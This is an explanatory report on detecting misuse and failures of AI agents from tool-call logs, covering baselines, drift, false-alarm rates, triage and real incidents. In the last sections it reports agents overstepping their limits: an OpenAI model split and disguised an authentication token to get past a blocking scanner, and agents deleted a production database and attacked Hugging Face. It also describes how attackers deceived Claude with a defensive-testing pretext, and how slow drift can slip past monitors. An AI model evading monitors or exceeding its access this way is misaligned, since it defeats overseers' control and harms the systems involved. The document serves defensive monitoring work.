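Faulty kettles lead more customers to request returns, with the usual number of calls per return, whereas an agent that repeats refunds makes more calls per return while the number of returns stays normal. Grouping calls by task separates these two cases, which the total can't do. Grouping still can't distinguish a bad batch from fraudsters posing as customers with broken kettles, because both would produce the same figures.

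*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring framework written at the bank Barclays, extends this approach by comparing an agent's behaviour with a baseline for its current goal. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), MI9 analyses tool calls using Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one period tend to rank higher than in another. Wang and colleagues report high detection with few false alarms over 1,000 scenarios. However, language models generated the traces, so the result is weak evidence of how much a real agent's behaviour varies.

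The shop should group its calls by agent, version and task, but not much more finely, because smaller groups have noisier counts. When the mean is 160, the Poisson limit is 24 per cent above it. For the 1,600 other sessions, which make 16 high-risk calls a day in total, the limit is 75 per cent above the mean.

### Starting and updating the baseline

A new agent has no history, so the shop can run it many times on the same test cases before launch, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* recommends, to learn how much its tool calls vary when nothing is wrong. But test customers behave more predictably than real ones, so in the first weeks of live use the shop should rely mainly on fixed rules, such as a maximum of three refunds per session without approval. It also shouldn't assume that a certain kind of call never happens because none appeared in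 the first 2,000 sessions. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,000 (the upper end of a 95 per cent interval), or three calls a day.

A model update can make the old baseline useless. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) calibrated a monitor on runs of an agent that used one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, then applied it to the same tasks and tools with another, Llama 3.1 8B. The monitor raised false alarms on 75 per cent of healthy runs, and its scores separated good runs from bad barely better than chance. It worked well again after recalibration on the new model.

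The shop can avoid some of this by giving a new version 10 per cent of sessions for a week while the old version handles the rest. Weekends and faulty kettles then affect both versions equally. At 0.08 high-risk calls per session, the new version would make about 112 in the week. Allowing for the clustering in its log, the shop could detect only a difference of about 40 per cent or more, so detecting a 10 per cent rise would take a much longer trial.

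This works only if the shop knows that the model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. The method requests one word fragment, tracks the probabilities the model assigns to the possible fragments, and costs about $0.14 a year per service. It flagged likely changes at several providers, but there was no independent record to confirm most of them. With a similar check on its own supplier, the shop would know when to suspect that its baseline is out of date.

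Worse, the baseline may already contain the fault. If a test copy of the agent has been paying out 20 real refunds a day since before the records began, those refunds count as normal and won't set off an alarm. The first sign may be a drop in the count when someone accidentally fixes the connection, so sudden drops are worth investigating too. Before accepting a baseline, the shop should read a sample of sessions and compare the log with its permission list and the payment company's statement.

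A single bad day can also distort the baseline. Suppose refunds double one Thursday and high-risk calls reach 300. If the shop leaves that day in its 28-day baseline, the mean rises to 165 and the standard deviation from 25 to 36. The limit then rises from 236 to 274, so a second, slightly smaller incident could pass unnoticed. The shop should remove days it knows were bad, or use the median and percentiles, which one extreme day hardly affects.

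Baselines that update themselves have a similar problem with slow change. If the daily number of high-risk calls grows by two each day, it is always only 29 above the average of the previous 28 days. The daily number could rise from 160 to 340 in three months and set off at most an occasional alarm.

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated an agent with six tools that gradually moved from mostly safe ones to riskier ones. When a detector compared recent calls with the agent's own history, its score peaked at 0.388, then fell to 0.270 as the history absorbed the change. A score measured against a frozen baseline kept rising, but it didn't cross its threshold of 0.20 until more than 200 steps after the change began. That score was already 0.15 during the baseline period and 0.22 at the end, which leaves little room between normal and abnormal. Fernandez later ran a test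 with a real agent framework but replaced the language model with a deterministic stand-in to remove the model's randomness, so the results don't show how often a working agent would cause false alarms.

However, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* cites a study by Shukla in which monitors with adaptive baselines detected four kinds of anomaly, including cost spikes, faster than fixed thresholds did. The two findings are compatible because an adaptive baseline suits abrupt changes and a frozen one suits gradual changes. Long-running agents may need a frozen baseline most. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) summarises a simulation by Rath of 847 workflows, in which behaviour began to drift after a median of 73 interactions. The shop can run both kinds of baseline and have a person review some sessions before it replaces the frozen one.

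### Watching many series

Monitoring ten tools in five groups produces 50 series. If each series raises a false alarm on one day in 500, a false alarm will occur about every ten days. With a looser test that gives each series a false alarm on 5 per cent of days, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 per cent.

A simple correction is to divide the 5 per cent by 50 and flag only series with a p-value of 0.001 or less. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed.) This misses a lot. Ba recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with k × 0.05 ÷ 50. It then flags every series up to the last one that passes:

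| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0015 | 0.002 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0028 | 0.003 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0090 | 0.004 | No |
| 5 | 0.0300 | 0.005 | No |

If no later series passes, the procedure flags three series, while the simple correction would flag one. On average, no more than 5 per cent of the flagged series should be false alarms if the series are independent. The shop's series are not independent, because a busy Monday raises most of them together, and measuring calls per session only partly reduces this effect.

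The procedure also treats each day separately, so a day when nothing is wrong still has a 5 per cent chance of at least one false flag, or about 18 such days a year. The shop would do better with a stricter level, such as 0.5 per cent, or with fewer series. It could set alerts on total high-risk calls, sessions with four or more such calls, the value of refunds and the mix of tools, and keep the other charts for investigations.

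### How well detectors have done in experiments

Most experiments on agent traces try to classify single sessions, whereas a daily chart is used to detect changes in the total. These experiments are still the best evidence of how much information tool calls contain. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) used 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions from RAS-Eval, a benchmark covering 80 tasks such as managing files and searching the web. Some detectors received only metadata (the tool's name, the response length and a hash of the arguments), while others received the content of the arguments and responses.

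Zavrak measured the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random attacked session a higher score than a random normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector using metadata alone scored 0.64, while the same type of detector scored 0.917 with content. With content, it caught 77 per cent of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of normal ones. The attacks mostly changed what the calls contained and left the choice of tools alone, so a record of tool names revealed little. Call counts also miss such changes. In one test run, the detector caught 87 per cent of attacks that altered both the arguments and the responses, but only 37 per cent of those that altered the arguments alone.

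Zavrak also found a flaw in the usual way of testing. If sessions from the same task appear in both the training and the test data, a detector can learn which tools belong to which task instead of what an attack looks like. The metadata detector scored 0.898 with such a split and 0.64 without it. A deployer should ask how a vendor split its data before trusting a high score.

Dubey's monitor is instead meant to catch failures while the agent is still working. It applies CUSUM to each step's text, the model's uncertainty and details of the action, and learns only from healthy runs. One passage of the paper describes all 2,823 runs in the data as live agents with real tools, but another describes only 770 that way. The monitor caught between 48 and 100 per cent of loops, depending on the dataset, but at most 20 per cent of cases in which the agent received the wrong document.

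This kind of detector needs time to work. On an outside collection of 1,882 runs, Dubey's monitor caught 4.8 per cent of failures with a false-alarm target of 5 per cent, which is no better than flagging runs at random. Most of those failures ended within three steps of starting, so the sum had no time to build up. Where at least nine steps followed, the monitor caught 51 per cent. A refund session of five calls gives a within-session CUSUM very little data.

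| Detector and data | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, neural network on content, RAS-Eval | 77% of attacks | 11% |
| Zavrak, decision trees on content, RAS-Eval | 93% of attacks | 7% |
| Zavrak, neural network on content, ATBench | 64% of attacks | 26% |
| Dubey, statistical monitor, own runs | 54% of failures | 17% |
| Dubey, fixed checks, the same runs | 60% of failures | 0 of 63 runs |
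| Dubey, statistical monitor, outside collection | 4.8% of failures | 5% (target) |

False alarms are the main obstacle to using such detectors on live traffic. Even with a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent, the invented shop would get 140 false alerts a day from its 2,000 sessions, and the share of alerts that were real would depend on how common misuse is. Other systems may do worse. Zavrak cites a study in which a detector trained on 35,000 synthetic traces wrongly flagged 66.7 per cent of harmless data. *TraceAegis* (2025), which checks whether an agent's usual sequences of actions meet set conditions, beat several large language models at spotting anomalies, but on a benchmark made for the purpose. According to Zavrak, it also needs labelled templates for each scenario.

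Dubey's fixed checks are the most useful result for a small deployer. They use the tool results an agent received to recompute the total it reports. Adding a check that the agent made every required call raised detection from 60 to 96 per cent. There were no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5 per cent, but a later set of 64 healthy runs produced none either. These checks need no baseline, so they still work after a model update or during a sale. The shop could check that no refund exceeds the price of the order and that no order gets the same refund twice. These rules would catch the €4,200 refund and the repeated payments at the first offending call. The statistics would then be needed for problems that no rule covers.

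## Finding the cause of a spike

Suppose the invented shop's agent makes 300 high-risk calls in one day, when the average is 160 and the control limit is 236. Chance is now an unlikely explanation. But 300 is only a total, and a reviewer still has to find out whether misuse, misconfiguration, a model's mistake or a change in workload produced the extra 140 calls. She can work through six checks:

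1. Recording: did the calls really happen?
2. Catalogue: did a tool or a tiering rule change?
3. Releases: did the agent's version, model, settings or permissions change?
4. Workload: did more customers write in, or ask for different things?
5. Concentration: does the rise come from one user, agent or session?
6. Traces: what happened in the sessions?

This order puts quick checks before slow ones. Comparing the log with the payment company's statement takes minutes, while reading a hundred conversations could take days. The reviewer can stop only after accounting for the whole rise. If a new release explains 100 of 140 extra calls, the reviewer still has to explain the other 40.

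The one good reason to break the order is that money may still be leaving the account. The concentration check takes a single query, and someone should investigate an account with 140 refunds before reading release notes.

### What each check involves

To check whether recording caused the spike, the comparison with the payment company's statement is usually enough. To check whether the catalogue did, the reviewer recounts that day and the previous four weeks under one version of the tiering rules. If the 300 then becomes 165, the spike came from a change in the rules rather than in the agent's behaviour. She should also list any tools that first appear in the log that day.

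Releases take longer to rule out because some of the changes happen at the model's supplier. According to Anthropic, raising Claude's effort setting makes it think longer, make more tool calls and check more of its work. The supplier can also change the default setting, as Anthropic says it did in Claude Code after users complained that one model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. But extra checking should mostly add low-risk calls, so a higher effort setting is a better explanation for a rise in order lookups than for 140 extra refunds.

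A new model can change an agent's calls even when the upgrade looks routine. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes the move from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 as mostly "drop-in", but mentions three differences in how the model behaves in an agent's loop. Fable 5.1 also returns an error if the developer's code forces it to call a tool, so an agent that relied on forced calls would suddenly produce errors and fewer calls.

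A spike may follow a release by coincidence. If the shop releases a new version twice a week, a spike with some other cause still has a 29 per cent chance of starting within 24 hours after a release, but only a 1.2 per cent chance of starting within one hour. The reviewer should therefore plot the calls by the minute, since a chart of daily totals can't show whether the spike started within an hour after the release.

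To check whether a heavier workload caused the spike, she looks at the number of sessions of each kind and the number of high-risk calls per session. If returns sessions rose from 400 to 790 and each made the usual 0.36 high-risk calls, the extra sessions account for all 140 additional calls. She still needs to rule out fraudsters posing as customers by finding the outside event that brought in 390 more customers, such as a faulty batch of kettles.

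The concentration check identifies which users, agents and sessions made more calls than usual. AWS offers something similar for calls to its own cloud services. An alert about an unusual call rate can list the users, software and error codes associated with it, with figures comparing the activity to a baseline (AWS, *CloudTrail record contents for Insights events for trails*). AWS (2025) has extended these alerts to calls that act on stored data, so they can also flag, for example, a surge in deletions.

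The reviewer should measure concentration in the extra calls only, leaving out the usual 160. An account that made 140 of 300 calls made less than half of them but may have caused the entire rise. She should also group the calls by more than account name. A fraud ring might use 70 accounts with two refunds each, which looks ordinary until she groups the refunds by bank account and finds that they all go to the same one. If an attacker hid instructions in a web page, the affected sessions may belong to unconnected customers and have only that page in common.

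Traces come last because they are slow to read, contain private conversations and often look fine on their own. *Insights Generator* (2026), a system that uses language models to diagnose agents from large sets of traces, works in a similar order. Its instructions tell a model to start with statistics over all the traces, then compare features of 50 to 100 of them, and then compare groups closely, two or three times with different samples. They also forbid it to generalise from fewer than 20 traces in a comparison.

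Twenty is a sensible minimum for the shop too, but a sample that small can easily miss rare fraud. If one in ten of the extra sessions is fraudulent, a random sample of 20 has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one fraudulent session, but the chance falls to 33 per cent if only one in fifty is. The sample should also include unmarked sessions from an ordinary day, because a reviewer who expects fraud will tend to find conversations that look suspicious.

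She should also write down the evidence that decided the case, because a verdict without a reason is little help to the next reviewer who sees the same pattern. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 12 employees of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that handles an organisation's security alerts, reviewed real alarms. Their decisions were correct in 83 per cent of cases, but they could seldom give a correct justification. The sample was small and came from a single centre.

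### Patterns and their look-alikes

The four causes tend to leave different patterns in the log. The patterns in this table are inferred from how each cause works rather than from measured spikes, so the table is better for deciding where to look than for confirming the cause.

| | Misuse | Misconfiguration | Model's mistake | Workload change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | A few accounts, or many with a payee or document in common | All sessions that use the changed setting | One kind of task, with many calls per session | Many customers, with normal calls per session |
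| Onset | Any time, often abrupt | Minutes after a change | After a model update, or when a tool slows down | Over hours or days, or on a set date |
| Error rate | Often higher, as the attacker tries things that don't work | Higher if a permission is missing, normal if there is one too many | Often higher, with invalid arguments or repeats | About normal |
| Targets | New payees or unfamiliar records | Systems or records the agent shouldn't reach | The same order again and again | The usual mix, or one product |
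| Match with a release | None, unless the release opened the gap | Close | Close if the model changed | None |
| Innocent case that looks the same | A business customer returns a whole pallet | A planned feature makes more high-risk calls by design | A customer returns four items from one order, with a refund for each | Already innocent, but fraudsters with a story about broken kettles look the same |

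Microsoft uses several of these signs in a service that looks for agents under attack. The service flags an agent that signs in more often than usual, tries to access resources it doesn't usually use, or is denied access to something it isn't authorised to use. Microsoft says the failed attempts may come from an attacker reusing the agent's credentials in the wrong place. The flags are good reasons to investigate, but they are poor evidence of who is responsible, because an engineer who connects the agent to the wrong database could set off all three in one morning.

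Repeated calls are the best clue that a model has made a mistake. *TrajAD* (2026) lists made-up tool parameters, infinite loops, and redundant actions that each look plausible but add up to wasted work as the common errors. A loop of 400 order lookups doesn't raise the count of high-risk calls. An agent that pays each refund twice adds just one extra call per customer and may produce no errors.

### Three spikes of 300 calls

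All three of these days are invented. Each has 300 high-risk calls, and the extra 140 come from a different cause each time.

| | Wrong permission | Hijacked account | Month-end refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk refunds (usually 140) | 140 | 280 | 280 |
| Emails to someone other than the customer (usually 15) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| High-risk database queries (usually 5) | 145 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **300** | **300** | **300** |
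| Start of the rise | 09:14 | 02:10 | 18:00 |
| Accounts behind the extra calls | 131 | 1 | 1 |
| Sessions behind the extra calls | 133 | 9 | 7 |
| Extra calls that failed | 2 | 52 | 3 |

On the day the agent had the wrong permission, the database's own log confirmed that the queries ran, and the tiering rules hadn't changed. The release check showed that the cause was version 3.9 of the agent, which went live at 09:00, fourteen minutes before the first unusual query. It used a database password that could change records, while the old one could only read them. The database software writes the tool's description from the account's permissions, so the description now included editing orders. When customers asked for a new delivery address, the agent now changed it directly instead of leaving a note for the staff.

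The agent changed customers' addresses that day, although its permission list allows it only to read the order database. A reviewer who started with the traces might have missed this and closed the case, because they show the agent correctly making changes that customers asked for. The settings the shop intended would have blocked the calls, so this is a misconfiguration. The reviewer should also check whether any of the 140 queries changed something other than an address, since the same password would let a customer persuade the agent to edit a price.

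In the hijacked account case, the payment statement matches the log, and the catalogue and releases check finds nothing. The workload check finds only nine more sessions, far too few to explain 140 refunds at the normal rate. But without one account, the day's total falls back to 160. That account belongs to a hotel chain with hundreds of old orders. Somebody added a new bank account to it at 01:55 and then asked for refunds just under the €50 approval limit. The payment system refused 52 of them because the orders were too old, and paid the other 88. The reviewer phones the hotel on the number in the original contract, and the manager knows nothing about the refund requests, so the reviewer concludes that the spike is misuse.

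The counts for the month-end run look much the same. The same tool accounts for the rise, H is the same, and all the extra calls again come from one account in a few long sessions. But here the account belongs to the shop's finance team, which uses the agent on the last working day of the month to pay refunds that were waiting for the warehouse. The runs began only in July, so a 28-day baseline contains one at most. Previous runs added 128 and 151 refunds.

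The date alone doesn't rule out fraud, because a dishonest employee could slip a few refunds of her own into the run. The reviewer compares the 140 order numbers with the warehouse's list of returned goods and checks that the money went back to the original cards. Everything matches, so workload caused the spike.

Security staff call a case like this a benign trigger rather than a false alarm, because the count really did rise and the alarm worked correctly. Microsoft's service gives reviewers a separate option for each. "Confirm safe" marks a false alarm and tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, while "Dismiss risk" can close a case and leave the system watching for similar activity. The shop should choose "Dismiss risk" for a month-end run, because otherwise a hijacker could escape detection by acting on the last day of the month.

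### Why most alerts are false

In the hijacked account, 140 extra calls pointed at one customer. A detector that judges sessions separately has much less to go on, and it makes 2,000 judgements a day. How many of its alerts are real depends on three numbers: the base rate π (the share of sessions that are misused), the detection rate d (the share of misused sessions that it flags) and the false-alarm rate f (the share of normal sessions that it flags):

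precision = (π × d) ÷ (π × d + (1 − π) × f)

Suppose one of the shop's 2,000 daily sessions is misused, and a detector catches 90 per cent of misused sessions with 1 per cent false alarms:

precision = (0.0005 × 0.9) ÷ (0.0005 × 0.9 + 0.9995 × 0.01) ≈ 0.043

About 4 per cent of alerts involve actual misuse. The shop gets about 21 alerts a day, and 20 of them are about ordinary customers. The next table changes one or two of the numbers at a time. Its last row shows a detector that catches slightly more misuse but wrongly flags 7 per cent of normal sessions.

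| Misused sessions a day | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 0.9 | 20 | 4.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 1% | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.9 | 2 | 31% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 1 | 93% | 7% | 0.9 | 140 | 0.7% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth greatly increases the share of alerts that are real, whereas perfect detection hardly changes it. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 2,200 normal sessions.

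In 2000, Axelsson made this argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that leave ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to wrongly flag no more than one record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. From research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, Axelsson concluded that most people would lose faith in an alarm that was false half the time. The exact limit was a guess, because there were no such experiments in computer security, but it hardly matters when only 4 per cent of alarms are real.

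Published tests of agent detectors tend to hide the problem of false alerts because they contain so many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test samples. They then tested several detectors of their own on recorded tool calls. One had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2 per cent its precision was 7.6 per cent, or 12.2 false alerts for every real one.

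The same detector would have a precision of about 80 per cent if half the sessions were attacks, and 0.2 per cent at the shop's base rate of one in 2,000. Both figures assume that it catches the same share of attacks and wrongly flags the same share of harmless sessions as in the test. That assumption is generous, because precision also depends on how many of the harmless sessions are "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks. Abbasi and colleagues moved the detector's precision at the 2 per cent base rate from 3.9 to 11.7 per cent by changing only the share of hard negatives. A shop with many bulk buyers and month-end runs would have more of them than a shop that sells single kettles.

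Detectors trained on one benchmark's synthetic traces also did no better than chance on recorded runs from a second benchmark. AlignmentCheck, a released monitor in which a language model reads the user's request and the agent's actions, did much better on those runs, with an AUROC of 0.930, despite having no training on either benchmark. But using a freely downloadable model and its own rule for raising alerts, its precision at a 2 per cent attack rate was only 9.6 per cent.

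A second, independent sign can rescue a weak alert. It is easiest to see this with odds:

odds after the sign = odds before × (share of misused sessions with the sign ÷ share of normal sessions with it)

After an alert from the 90 per cent detector, the odds of misuse are 0.9 to 20, or 0.045. Suppose half of misused sessions follow a change of bank account within the past day, but only 0.5 per cent of normal sessions do. Finding such a change multiplies the odds by 100, to 4.5, which makes the chance of misuse about 82 per cent. This assumes the alert and the account change are independent signs, and the half of misused sessions without a new bank account would remain among the doubtful alerts. The concentration check is useful for the same reason, since nine alerts about one hotel at two in the morning are far stronger evidence of misuse than nine alerts about nine different customers.

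The shop checks the chart of daily totals only once a day, so chance produces very few false alarms. But most real rises will probably come from releases, busy days and planned work rather than misuse, as two of the three invented spikes did. The shop should record the cause of each spike. After a year or two, this record would provide its best estimate of how likely the next spike is to be misuse.

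### How alerts turn out in practice

The most detailed published outcomes for an agent monitor come from Snowflake, which sells a platform for storing and analysing data. Its detector reads the whole trace of a session, including the user's request and the results of the tool calls, and looks for cyber misuse. Snowflake's reviewers went through 610 sessions that it had flagged in the company's internal data:

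| Outcome | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

The precision is therefore 3.4 per cent, or 8 per cent if all the candidates and unresolved cases turn out to be real. The 3.4 per cent figure is close to the 4 per cent in the invented example only by coincidence. Snowflake doesn't give the number of sessions in the data, so readers can't work out the base rate or the false-alarm rate.

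The review also can't show how many cases the detector missed beyond the 21 the reviewers found, because they read only sessions it had flagged. Snowflake was testing its own product, and it cautions that these figures don't measure accuracy in production. The figures also don't apply to an alarm based on counts, because the detector judges whole traces.

The reasons for the false alerts are more useful to other companies than the percentage. Most of the flagged work was legitimate, such as checking permissions, fixing environments or reviewing security, but it used the same methods as an attack. Snowflake found that it couldn't judge an event by the method or the model's confidence without context. Reading the events in sequence let its reviewers establish who had started the task, whether it stayed within what that person was authorised to do, and whether anything significant had happened.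 The shop's reviewer could usefully check her traces for the same things.

Another Snowflake post shows how much a record of authorisations can help. Snowflake ran the detector for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions from staff who test the company's security by attacking it. The detector initially found risky activity by all of them, but issued no alerts once it took into account what they were allowed to test. In about 12,000 traces from ordinary engineers, it flagged three people. One alert was correct, because an agent had shut down a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by software development that looked like network mapping. The company now runs the detector on about 18,000 traces a day and flags fewer than 0.2 per cent of them, or about 36.

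In these trials, three other models also reviewed every trace, including those the detector had cleared, and people examined the cases on which the models disagreed. This is a reasonable way to look for misses, although Snowflake doesn't report how many the review found. The three models could also all miss the same problems.

Conventional security teams have a similar experience on a larger scale. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed 115 million network alerts recorded at a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Only 0.01 per cent were related to successful attacks, while 49 per cent were benign triggers and at least 27 per cent were failed attempts. Four of the 11 successful attacks in that period could not have been detected even by investigating every network alert.

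An alert count means little without a record of what the alerts turned out to be. Codenotary, which sells monitoring for agents, claims that about 7 per cent of more than three million daily interactions set off its detectors, according to Techzine. That would be about 210,000 alerts a day. Most arose during legitimate work, and the company doesn't say how many were real problems.

### Screening everything, then reading a few sessions

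A language model could do much of the reading, but having one study all 2,000 sessions would be expensive. A common compromise is to screen every session with a cheaper method and have the model read only those that stand out. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview in September 2026, works this way. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* illustrates it with an agent that looks up a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has fetched the entire catalogue.

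None of these calls fails or breaks a rule. The statistical pass flags the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive. A language model then processes the exchange, classifies it as systematic copying of the catalogue by the user, and generates an explanation. The finding has critical severity and a probability of 95 per cent, and includes a recommendation to limit or block the tool for that user. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* also lists a third layer, which examines individual tool calls and the history of their arguments.

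The example shows convincingly what happened, but it is less clear that the user did anything wrong. The user could be a competitor, or a wholesaler whose contract includes a monthly copy of the catalogue. A model that sees only the trace has no information about the contract. Google Cloud defines a finding's confidence score as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. A wholesaler's monthly download might well be anomalous, so the 95 per cent score shouldn't settle whether the user did anything wrong. The overview gives no detection rate or precision for the service.

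Two layers can improve precision considerably, at a price. Suppose the statistical pass flags 60 per cent of misused sessions and 2 per cent of normal ones, and the model then confirms 90 per cent of the misused sessions it reads and 5 per cent of the normal ones. At the invented shop:

| | Misused sessions | Normal sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1 | 1,999 |
| Flagged by the statistical pass | 0.6 | 40 |
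| Confirmed by the model | 0.54 | 2 |

The model reads about 41 sessions a day, and 21 per cent of the final alerts are real. But the shop now catches only 54 per cent of misuse, because the model never reads sessions that the statistical pass doesn't flag. A single refund of €4,200 in a session of five calls would probably go unflagged, unless the statistics include amounts. The model may also wrongly flag more than 5 per cent of the 40 normal sessions it reads, since these are the ones that look most like misuse.

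Google's service also requires the full text of prompts and responses, so an organization that keeps only daily totals or a few facts from each call couldn't use it. It works only for agents built with Google's development kit and running on its platform, with their logs stored in the United States.

### Asking the person who gave the task

OpenAI has taken another approach with an internal model that works unsupervised for long periods, because checking each action separately had proved too weak. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a scanner blocked the model because its code contained an authentication token. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them when the code ran. A count of actions by risk tier would have recorded these steps as ordinary commands.

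After such incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews it and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This solves much of the context problem, because the person who gave the task knows what they asked for. It suits a company whose main worry is the model itself. At the invented shop, it would be useless against the hijacked account because the thief would receive the alert.

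OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The post doesn't give the number of alerts, the share that were false or the number of sessions monitored, so the monitor's precision can't be compared with Snowflake's 21 in 610.

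## What call counts would have shown in real incidents

The three spikes of 300 calls are invented, so their causes are clear-cut. Five real incidents from 2025 and 2026 are a harder test of what we can learn from counting calls. The last column of this table is inferred from what the agents did, since none of the organisations involved appears to have published its calls by risk tier.

| Incident | When it happened | When the agent's operator or supplier noticed | Count most likely to have moved |
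|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Anthropic's coding agent | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Calls per second from one account |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | Connections to the internet |
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Writes to a software package store |
| OpenAI agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | August 2026 | Visits to new websites |
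| Coding agent's deletion of a production database | July 2025 | July 2025 | None before the harm |

### Several operations a second

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the clearest case of misuse. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

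The attackers built a framework that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In one typical stretch, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing the code to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

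At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations a second. At only two a second, an agent would get through the invented shop's 20,000 daily calls in under three hours. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, but doesn't say how long the campaign had been running by then or what limit it crossed.

Call counts would have been useful only if kept separately for each account, because a few calls a second would be too few to notice in the total traffic of a company that serves thousands of businesses.

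The rate also wouldn't have shown that this was misuse. Anthropic treats it as proof only that the model was working autonomously instead of answering a person's questions. A security firm with a signed contract could run the same framework at the same speed, and a harmless agent stuck in a loop because of a wrong setting could make calls just as fast. The number of distinct targets would probably have been a better clue, because a tester can name the client who hired it, and 30 unrelated organisations are unlikely to have hired the same tester without any of them knowing about the work. This is an inference, as Anthropic doesn't compare the campaign with legitimate testing.

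Anthropic mentions another measurable sign, a large gap between how much data went into the model and how much text came out. It takes this as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations. But a law firm's agent that summarises long contracts would show the same gap.

The attackers were the deployer here, the party that usually has the best view of an agent, so only Anthropic and the victims could have counted anything. The victims might have noticed failed logins, since Claude tried stolen credentials on one internal system after another and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work. A deliberate adversary can also stay within normal volumes.

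### Counting techniques instead of calls

Anthropic later examined whether simple counts identify the most dangerous attackers. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, such as extracting stored passwords, grouped by purpose into 14 tactics. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

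Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Anthropic added the three instead of multiplying them so that an attacker who had built working malware but had no known victim would remain visible rather than score zero.

Accounts that used more techniques had only slightly higher risk scores. The correlation was 0.27, so the number of techniques explains about 7 per cent of the variation in scores. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 and used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

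Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to orchestration, meaning that it chained techniques together with little human involvement. The group had connected ordinary hacking tools to Claude Code as MCP servers, so the agent could run a tool in a live network, read the result and choose the next step. ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration, so a table of techniques can't show it.

The kind of technique an account used was more informative than the number of techniques. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used a model for lateral movement, which means getting from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Lateral movement made up 0.7 per cent of all observations, but those 54 accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. By contrast, 69 per cent of accounts used a model to develop malware or other attack tools, and techniques that common barely separated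 high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. This gives some support for sorting calls into tiers by possible harm, because a few actions inside a live network indicated more danger than many preparatory ones.

Risk can rise while a chart of counts stays flat. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves of the year-long study, but the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5 to 56.1 per cent. Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed to the rise, but they also saw more attackers asking for help with live operations.

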